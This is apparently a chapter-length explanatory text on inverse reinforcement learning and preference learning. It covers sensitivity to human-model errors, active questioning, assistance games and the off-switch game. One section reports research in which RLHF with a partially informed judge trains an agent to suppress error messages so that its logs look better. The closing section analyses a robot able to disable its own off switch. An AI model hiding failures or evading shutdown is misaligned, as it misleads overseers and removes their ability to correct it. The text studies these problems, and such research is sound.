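If a commuter takes route B on 73% of mornings and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.002. If the model predicts 12%, the divergence is 1.0. If the model assigns zero probability to something the person sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

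### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues first prove that a very small error in the model of the human can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and a learner that picks the reward weights under which the recorded actions are most probable. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and under every reward function, yet the squared error in the learner's inferred weights is more than half the largest possible.

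In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 1 favours high numbers and a θ near 0 favours low ones. The person's true θ is close to 0, but they overvalue a narrow interval of numbers next to 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. The learner sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person would choose from it less than once in a thousand times, so the overvaluation barely affects the divergence.

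This construction is highly artificial because the person's odd behaviour occurs at exactly the actions in the data set, as if someone had designed the bias after seeing the data. New choices from the same person would probably fall outside the sliver and point to low numbers.

### A bound for smoother behaviour

To rule out such spikes, Hong and colleagues assume that both the person's behaviour and the learner's model are strongly log-concave. This means that as the reward weights change, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards, by at least an amount c. Under this assumption, they prove that:

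average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Suppose the commuter's β is 0.4 but the learner assumes 0.5. The learner is given that each minute of driving counts as −1 unit and estimates the value of the scenery, which is really 6 minutes. The commuter takes B 69% of the time, whereas the learner's model predicts 73% for that value, so the divergence is 0.004. With plenty of data, the learner infers a value of 5.6 minutes, a squared error of 0.16. If the scenery must be worth between 0 and 8 minutes, c is 0.022 and the bound is 0.37, which is reasonably informative. But if the scenery could be worth up to 20 minutes, c drops to 0.00008 and the bound rises to 99. The commuter would take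 B almost every morning whether the scenery were worth 19 minutes or 20, so the choices barely distinguish these values.

Hong and colleagues defend log-concavity with the intuition that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also give a counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so a nearly optimal person violates the assumption. Moving up is worth 7 whether θ is 3 or 7, so the learner cannot tell from that choice which value of θ is correct.

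For some biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself. One is myopia, which they represent as a person using a lower discount factor than the learner assumes:

average divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × (gap between the discount factors) / [(1 − learner's factor) × (1 − person's factor)]

With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 40. This is uninformative, because with rewards between −1 and 1 the divergence cannot exceed about 21 in this setting. Even if the person's discount factor were 0.899, the bound would be 0.8, nearly the divergence between taking B 73% of the time and a prediction of 12%. The bound is linear, so it shrinks to zero as the model improves, but it is useful only for very small errors.

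### Gridworlds and Lunar Lander

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were well within these bounds. They simulated people in three gridworlds, each with lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. Moves failed to go as intended 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often, and others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner had to infer the reward for reaching the goal while assuming that people had neither bias.

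In all three gridworlds, a small divergence led to a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The size of the bias predicted the error less well. The same misjudgement of risk caused more error in one gridworld than in the others, though it also changed behaviour more there.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. They simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power and pilots who had not finished learning the game.

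They then recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained one policy to imitate them all. This policy often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, because the players did not properly allow for gravity. The learner modelled the human as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As the researchers increased the share of the human policy, the error in the inferred location fell, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

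This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about people. The learner had to infer only one number, and pooling the players hid the differences between them. Each successive mixture also captured a little more of every mistake the players made, whereas psychologists are more likely to capture one bias well and miss another entirely. Still, the result agrees with Chan and colleagues' simulations, in which assuming the right type of bias often helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

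### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the human model leave the learner's conclusions intact, given unlimited data. They considered two standards, that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, that it ranks every policy in the same order.

| Learner's human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
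|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None (the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best action most often in every state | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The optimality model is the most fragile because it assumes that every action the person takes is one of the best available, so a single habitual slip changes the inferred preferences. The model also does badly on Hong and colleagues' measure, a divergence that is infinite if the person ever does something the model rules out.

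The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. People can make any mistakes, however often, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. Occasional carelessness meets this condition, but many systematic biases do not. For example, a commuter who wrongly believes that the slower of two routes is faster will usually take it.

People can also violate the condition without any false belief. Suppose a driver can take a main road worth 1 unit, or a turning that leads to two lanes worth 0.8 each. Under the maximum causal entropy model with β at 1, having two options adds log 2 to the value of the turning, raising it to 1.49, so the driver takes it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the turning is better. The divergence between the two models is only 0.06.

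A wrong β is harmless in these theorems because it only rescales the reward. In the earlier example, a learner that estimates both weights from a variety of routes would infer that each minute reduces the reward by 0.8 units and that the scenery adds 4.8 units. The scenery is still worth 6 minutes of driving, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. The earlier error of 0.4 minutes arose because that learner had fixed the penalty per minute in advance. Villin and colleagues also treat a wrong β as a rescaled reward, and they bound the resulting loss by the square of the relative mismatch.

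### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The discount factor has no such protection. Suppose a person expects a reward of 10 after ten steps and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the reward is worth 3.5 to them now. A learner that assumes 0.8 would infer a reward of 32 from the same behaviour, while one that assumes 0.89 would infer 11.2. Economists' estimates of how fast people discount vary considerably, so an error as large as 0.1 is plausible.

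Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee finding even the best policies. They presumed that a nearly right factor would give a nearly right ranking of policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor leaves the learner unable to guarantee that its inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies. Two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart.

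The figure of 0.5 arises because, as with transfer to new environments, potential shaping can produce two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour under one discount factor but rank policies in nearly opposite ways under another. The learner observes the same behaviour in both cases, so it returns the same answer. If the two reward functions are almost 1 apart, that answer cannot be much closer than 0.5 to both.

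The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about where actions lead, or about where the person believes they lead. Suppose a driver believes that a turning is equally likely to lead to a clear road or a traffic jam, and values the turning at 1 unit on average. The rewards could be 101 for the clear road and −99 for the jam, or the other way round. If the learner thinks the chance of a clear road is 60%, the turning is worth 21 units under the first pair of rewards and −19 under the second. The theorem applies even if the learner is wrong about only one action in one state.

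These examples again need extreme reward functions, so a learner whose prior favours simple ones may avoid the problem if the true reward function is simple. Skalse and Abate describe a probabilistic version of this idea. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being simple, and the learner always chooses a simple one, then any guarantee that holds for simple reward functions holds with at least 95% probability. Nobody has established that people's preferences are simple in the required sense.

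### Why the two sets of results seem to conflict

For the same bias, a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the model improves, and Skalse and Abate prove that no useful guarantee exists. Both results can be true because they rest on different choices:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between the weights | Difference in how the reward functions rank policies |
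| Reward functions that fit the data | Exactly one | Usually many |
| What the guarantee must cover | The average data set, if behaviour is log-concave | Every candidate reward function |

The assumption that only one reward function fits matters because it excludes the shaped alternatives on which Skalse and Abate's argument depends. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate issue, but Skalse and Abate object that it is present in most real cases. They also criticise log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

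The measures of error can give opposite results. Doubling every reward produces a large squared distance but does not change the ranking. If the commuter prefers B by 0.01 units and the learner infers a preference for A by 0.01, the squared error is tiny but the ranking is reversed.

In that case the squared distance seems the better guide, because the commuter loses only 0.01 units if the learner follows the wrong ranking. But this reasoning depends on knowing β, because a very erratic commuter's strong preference can look just like a weak one. If the learner assumes the wrong β, it may dismiss a preference that matters to the commuter.

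Skalse and Abate use faint preferences like these to prove that, for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding small reward functions does not help, since adding 100 units to every route makes the rewards large without making the preference any stronger. However, an estimate from a limited sample also differs slightly from the true behaviour, so the same objection applies to any finite data set, even when the human model is perfect. This is a very strict standard, since a learner with a correct model and enough trips will get the direction of any clear preference right.

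The pessimistic theorems show that no guarantee can cover every possible person, but they do not show that large errors are common. The optimistic theorems apply to well-behaved cases, and a learner may be unable to tell whether it is facing one. Skalse and Abate recommend caution when using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. They advise checking the learned reward function and combining it with other evidence.

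### Misjudging the options a person had

A learner can have the right β, discount factor and dynamics and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. As with the commuter whose usual route was closed, the choice is not evidence of how the person would compare the two options.

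To see when such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids with lava. They gave a robot various incorrect lists of the paths each person could have chosen, and measured how much less reward it earned than a robot with the correct list.

| Could the person choose the best path? | Robot's list of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
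| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Missing some options and including false ones | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Missing some options and including false ones | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually made no difference, but the largest loss in the last row was 24.7. The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the person can choose only between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list contains that path and several shorter, safer ones, the robot infers that the person prefers a long path through lava.

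Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, which makes this extreme case less likely. The apparent benefit in the second row is weak support for this advice, because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns that case into the one in the first row. A long list also misled the robot about the peanuts. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot could instead check its list with the person when a choice looks implausible.

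Limited attention can have a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as if some objects were not there. A driver who overlooks a patch of ice will drive over it, and a learner that assumes full attention may infer that the driver does not mind the risk of skidding. The paper's method assumes that the reward is known and infers what the driver tends to overlook.

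In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The consequences of hitting a parked car were so serious that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias, so it had little effect on their behaviour. The biases with the most serious potential consequences may therefore be the hardest to detect. The researchers also applied the method to real road scenes, but with simulated drivers.

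### Evidence from people

Tests with real people are scarce, partly because researchers rarely know a person's true reward function and so cannot measure the error in an inferred one. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the rewards in a game, but they can then test only the situations the game includes. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, people's comparisons fitted the regret model better than the total-reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when actions have predictable results, as they did in that game, the regret model makes the same predictions as one in which people judge how much a path improved their prospects.

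The two models differ when outcomes depend on luck. If a van enters a tunnel that leads to a random exit, and one exit is disastrous, entering has no regret as long as it was the best decision. The lucky and unlucky trips therefore have equal regret, but a person who judges by prospects would prefer the lucky one. The original data could not show which model is right, and a learner that chose the wrong one would make errors only after moving to a less predictable task.

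Training people to answer as the learner assumes they will, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, could reduce the mismatch between the model and the human without a better theory of human behaviour. But it works only for feedback that people give deliberately, and the training did not always carry over to a new game.

Researchers working from existing records cannot retrain the people in them or ask what they knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a doctor's decision may look like a mistake only because the record omits something the doctor saw. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal, instead of adding a bias to the human model. A large change would suggest that either the record or the assumption of optimality is wrong,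 though behaviour alone may not reveal which.

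## Missing evidence and choosing what to ask

Evidence about preferences can be accurate and still have gaps. A person demonstrating a task may pay little attention to something they care about, and a person judging a machine's work may see only part of it. The learner can model such a gap or ask a question to fill it.

### Features that demonstrations neglect

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they care but had too much else to think about. Standard IRL treats the inconsistency as a sign that the distance hardly matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, allow for both explanations by giving each feature its own β:

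P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × fᵢ(path)), summed over the features i

Here θᵢ is the reward weight on feature i, fᵢ(path) is the amount of that feature along the path, and βᵢ measures how reliably the demonstrations reflect the weight. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. Otherwise, we can infer only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ from them. Using the wrong β for a single feature changes the inferred trade-offs between features, whereas an error in a β shared by the whole task only rescales the weights.

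The robot looks for neglected features in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature and among others who ignore it. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable set of neglected features. A language model rules out features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork.
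3. It tells the person what it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account.
4. It learns the reward again, with a high β for the named features and a low β for the rest in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones.

How much a feature varies is an imperfect guide to whether the person is paying attention to it. If the laptop always stood in a far corner, its distance might vary little whether or not the person cared about it.

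Merker and colleagues had 12 people give corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked without guidance, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it had neglected. They scored each learned reward function by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest, on a scale from 0 for the worst test path to 1 for the best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

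The changes are small, and the improvement depended on step 4. Without the separate β values, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. With them, the other conditions did almost as well as the explanation, and the remaining differences were not significant. But using separate values is justified only when the learner has information about what the person was attending to, which the explanation provides. People who had watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

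The explanations did not significantly reduce people's workload, and five people preferred the explanation while five preferred watching the robot. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could find neglected features. The researchers also told everyone that all the features mattered, so the study did not test whether the method can recognise when someone does not care about a feature.

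### Judges who see only part of what happened

The person giving feedback may also lack evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a person who compares an AI agent's attempts at a task but sees only a log of each one. They assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, using the reward that person expects given their beliefs about what happened. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between these beliefs and the facts, so it trains the agent to behave in ways that look good to the person.

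In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. The total value is 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if it installs both, −4 if the second installation fails, and −5 if it fails and the agent suppresses the error message. Suppressing the message leaves the same log as if the agent had never tried the second installation. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and a judge who sees this log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely. The judge then values the log at (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2.

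| Policy | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try both and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try both and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this judge's comparisons would teach the agent to hide errors, because the judge rates a silent log above a visible failure unless it thinks the probability of a hidden failure is more than 5/6.

A more suspicious judge creates the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The judge then values stopping at −4.4 and trying openly at −2.5, which is the true value of trying openly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

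Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that if what happened fully determines the log, at least one of the failures must occur whenever the policies that look best to the judge differ from those that are best. Compared with an optimal policy, the learned policy makes the judge overestimate its results more, gives up reward so that the judge underestimates its results less, or does both. Deceptive inflation is defined by the judge's beliefs and does not require the agent to intend anything.

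### Modelling what the judge believes

A learner that knows the judge's beliefs can attribute each judgement to what the judge thought had happened. But some ambiguity may remain, even with unlimited comparisons. In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two outcomes from the judge's choices. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, values of 31 with suppression and −9 without it fit those choices as well as the true value of 11 for both. A learner that chose the first pair would still train the agent to hide errors.

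Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on four versions of such installation tasks, using a simulated judge. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. A learner with an exact model of the judge's beliefs found it in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the judgements had left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related source of error. An inaccurate model of the environment distorts beliefs about hidden states, and these distort the features from which the learner infers the reward.

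People do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person judging the AI thinks each one is present. In one example, a person evaluating code misses a security vulnerability in an otherwise valid program. If this person never notices a vulnerability in any program, their scores are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so a learner could end up rewarding insecure code.

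Adding one program with a vulnerability that the person does notice can solve the problem. If they give it −3, and give 1 to a program that seems valid and otherwise unremarkable, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −4. The learner can then apply this weight to the vulnerability the person missed. More generally, the reward is identifiable if the feature lists the person has in mind can be added and subtracted to produce the true feature list of every possible behaviour.

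This requires the learner to know which vulnerabilities the judge noticed and to detect the others itself. Lang and Forré propose, but have not tested, using large AI models to represent both the features and the judge's beliefs about them. They show that such a model need not match the judge's concepts exactly, as long as a linear translation connects the two and respects the judge's beliefs.

### Expected information gain

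A learner can often fill a gap by asking a question, and active learning is the study of which question to ask. A common rule is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer given r)

H is entropy, −Σ P × log₂ P, measured in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function r, because the person's choice is noisy. The difference is also how much the learner can expect its uncertainty about r to fall.

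In the commuter example, the chance of choosing B over A is 0.73 under S (scenery matters) and 0.12 under N (it does not), or 0.425 on average at even odds. The entropy of the answer is 0.98 bits, and the average entropy given the hypothesis is 0.68, so watching one choice yields an expected 0.30 bits. The learner needs one bit to settle the question completely. The table compares this with other choices the learner could offer:

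| Alternative to route A | Chance of choosing it under S | Chance under N | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic, 4 minutes longer (route B) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Scenic, 3 minutes longer | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Scenic, 20 minutes longer | 0.001 | 0.00005 | Less than 0.001 |
| Not scenic, equally fast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row shows why the formula subtracts the noise. The answer to this question is as unpredictable as possible, but each answer has the same probability under both hypotheses, so asking cannot help the learner choose between them. A learner that picked the question with the most unpredictable answer would ask this one.

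Each comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information. To calculate the information gain, the learner also needs a sample of reward functions from its posterior, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. Zhou and Biyik developed an approximate posterior that takes less computation to sample, and their method ran more than 40 times faster than one that sampled the weights of the network's last layer. They also tried choosing questions by how unpredictable the answer was and by how much the sampled networks disagreed. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five of the methods they compared for estimating uncertainty.

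### Asking designers to compare reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to a designer's written objectives. The system selects a small set of reward functions for their expected information gain, and the designer chooses from that set instead of writing a single proxy.

The paper's example is an assistant that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function correctly selects a $7 nonstop flight in training, so she never notices that it has no penalty for overnight flights. The system then offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but she chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

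Small sets also reduce IRD's computation, because the system needs only the behaviour that the few reward functions on offer produce. It can compute this behaviour beforehand for a pool of 100 functions, so it does no planning while the designer waits. It builds each set by repeatedly adding the function that would most increase the information gain, which worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

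The researchers tested the method only with simulated designers, who chose among 100 flights or navigated a grid. Larger sets gave better results on the first question, but small sets, even random ones, overtook full IRD after about five questions. Actively choosing the sets improved the results further. Another version, in which the designer adjusted the weight on one feature while the system fixed the others at informative values, also worked well. The method cannot learn about features that never appear in the training environment, such as Alice's lava, because no choice among reward functions there depends on them.

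### Questions about neglected features

Asking for more demonstrations gives the work back to the person who struggled to demonstrate the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask for comparisons instead. It adjusts the prior using the same diagnosis of which features the demonstrations neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the information-gain rule selects questions about them.

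In simulations with 20 combinations of task and neglected features, this prior improved the reward recovered by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. If the diagnosis wrongly labels a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discards good evidence and does worse until the answers to its questions replace that evidence.

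The robot can also ask the person to focus on the neglected features when answering. The learner then assumes that the other features do not affect the answer, so it learns nothing from two paths that differ only in those other features. In a study of 12 people, the adjusted prior and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward after ten questions, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

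But in simulations with one neglected feature, a narrow focus improved results for only the first few questions, after which they declined. The answers showed which way the person wanted the feature to go, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not worked out when to do so.

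### Choosing comparisons for AI judges

Developers of large language models can save money by replacing some human judges with AI ones, but an AI judge may have biases that the target population does not share. Checking the judge against human answers on a random set of comparisons may not be enough, because biases that cancel out across that set may not cancel out across the comparisons a learner selects for itself.

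Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the reward and the judge's bias together. With one reward weight and one bias, the information that remains about the reward is:

effective information = A − C² / D

The effective information about the reward is A − C²/D, where A is the information the labels would carry about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information they carry about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Suppose a judge favours long answers more than people do, and the learner wants to know how much people value accuracy. If the more accurate answer is longer in both of two comparisons, then A, C and D are all 2 in suitable units, and the effective information is 2 − 4/2 = 0. If it is longer in one comparison and shorter in the other, C is 0 and the effective information is 2. A rule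 based only on A would rate the two pairs of comparisons equally.

The method also prioritises information that would change the resulting policy. Du and colleagues tested it on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, with 17 AI judges and 15 combinations of labelling budgets. It reduced the average regret of a stand-in policy by 29.1% compared with a method that corrected for bias in the same way but did not account for bias when selecting comparisons. The learner has to estimate the form of the bias from past human and AI judgements, and errors in this estimate can make the method perform worse than that alternative.

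### What questions cost and cannot fix

Information gain does not account for the effort of answering. In the two robot studies, which had different participants, comparisons took much less physical effort than demonstrations, but the difference in overall workload was not significant. The simulations in *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumed that people answer just as accurately when they have more options to compare, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. Some information is also not worth the effort. If route A is closed, knowing whether the commuter likes scenery won't change which of the two routes to recommend.

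A more basic problem is that the learner calculates the gain using only the reward functions it considers possible. In one of the 2018 simulations, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the learner assumed it was linear. After 20 questions, the learner had little uncertainty left but still performed badly in new environments.

The rule can stop the learner from asking the question that would reveal its mistake. Suppose the commuter's real motive is to avoid the junction on route A, but the learner considers only S and N. The commuter still chooses B 73% of the time, so the learner becomes confident of S. Offering the same choice on a morning too dark for a view would reveal the error, because the commuter would still usually take B. But under both S and N, the chance of B on such a morning is 0.12, so the expected gain is zero and the learner never asks this question.

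## Acting while uncertain about what people want

Asking a question takes up someone's time, so a machine would sometimes do better to act on a guess, wait for a correction or leave the decision to the person. An assistance game treats learning and acting as a single problem, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues published an early version of the model in 2014. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general definition. It extends an MDP in three ways:

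- A person and a robot both act, and the next state depends on both actions.
- The reward also depends on parameters θ, which represent what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it.
- Both players receive the same reward.

A robot that shares a person's reward should help the person get what they want, rather than pursue the same things for itself. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee. The model assumes that the person has a reward function to share, and the next section covers objections to this assumption.

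The robot's posterior over θ summarises everything it needs from the past, so the problem reduces to a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here θ. Such problems are still very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation exponentially, which made somewhat larger games solvable.

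Uncertainty about the reward affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot can still learn more about it. If it can't, by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, it need only maximise the average reward. So, unlike the worst-case planner that went round the lava, the robot holds back because waiting might help it learn what to do.

### Why the person has a reason to teach

Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 model, the person also chooses a strategy and may give up some reward now to help the robot do better later.

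Suppose a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5. From the two staples, the robot infers that a staple is worth 0.75 on average, and it makes 90 staples.

If θ is 0.49, those staples are worth 45.9, but 50 of each item would be worth 50. The person can get 50 of each by making one paperclip and one staple, which loses 0.02 units and gains 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

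Teaching in this way breaks ordinary IRL's assumption about demonstrators, but it can help even a robot that runs ordinary IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations on a grid for 500 random reward functions, and a robot learned from them by maximum entropy IRL. In one example, an expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while a teacher visited both of the high-reward areas. Overall, robots that learned from the teacher lost significantly less reward than those that learned from the expert.

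*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes research in which IRL algorithms learned more from human demonstrations when people were deliberately showing what to do. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that optimal teaching requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so simply doing the task may be easier.

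### Reading actions as lessons

A robot can learn more from a teacher if it knows the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

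Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall one and ignores the robot would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, and the robot puts its block on top. A person who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this mistake by choosing differently.

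A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons one step further. If the person had wanted the tall shape, they could have put a block on top, which would have removed all doubt. They put it at the side instead, so the robot infers that they want the wide shape and places its own block at the side too.

This goes wrong if the person was not trying to signal anything. For the same 20% prior, the average rewards are:

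| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes actions literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot reads actions as teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 arises because people who want the tall shape but ignore the robot put their block at the side half the time, and the robot misreads that choice. In this example, the robot should assume the person is teaching only if it thinks that is more likely than not. Milli and Dragan argued in 2019 that wrongly assuming a person is teaching does more harm than failing to recognise that they are. Hadfield-Menell describes a more extreme case, in which a person's actions serve only as a code. The person and robot can learn optimally if they share the code, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes it differently.

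Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects people to teach it is easier to steer, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Their example supports this, because a person who knows how the robot interprets actions can get either shape. But people have to discover this first, and until they do, the literal robot serves them better on average.

The paper also proves that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal joint strategy when each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of possible actions for each player. The paperclip game does not meet these conditions, because making one of each slightly reduces the person's reward. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, and the tests used only the block example.

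### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. Suppose a household robot is considering throwing away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth +4 to the owner if they are rubbish (probability 0.6) and −5 if the owner needs them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner decide.

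| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let an owner who never errs decide | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

A robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or let a person decide. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, because they stop the robot only when the action would be harmful. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

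If the owner errs with probability e, deferring is worth 2.4 − 4.4e. A mistaken veto loses 4 units in the 60% of cases where the papers are rubbish, and a mistaken approval loses 5 in the other 40%. Deferring therefore beats acting only when e is below about 0.45.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Boltzmann rationality assumes. With β at 0.5, the owner wrongly vetoes the plan 12% of the time and wrongly approves it 8% of the time, so deferring is worth 1.96. Deferring remains the best choice unless β falls below about 0.04, when the owner's decision is close to a coin toss.

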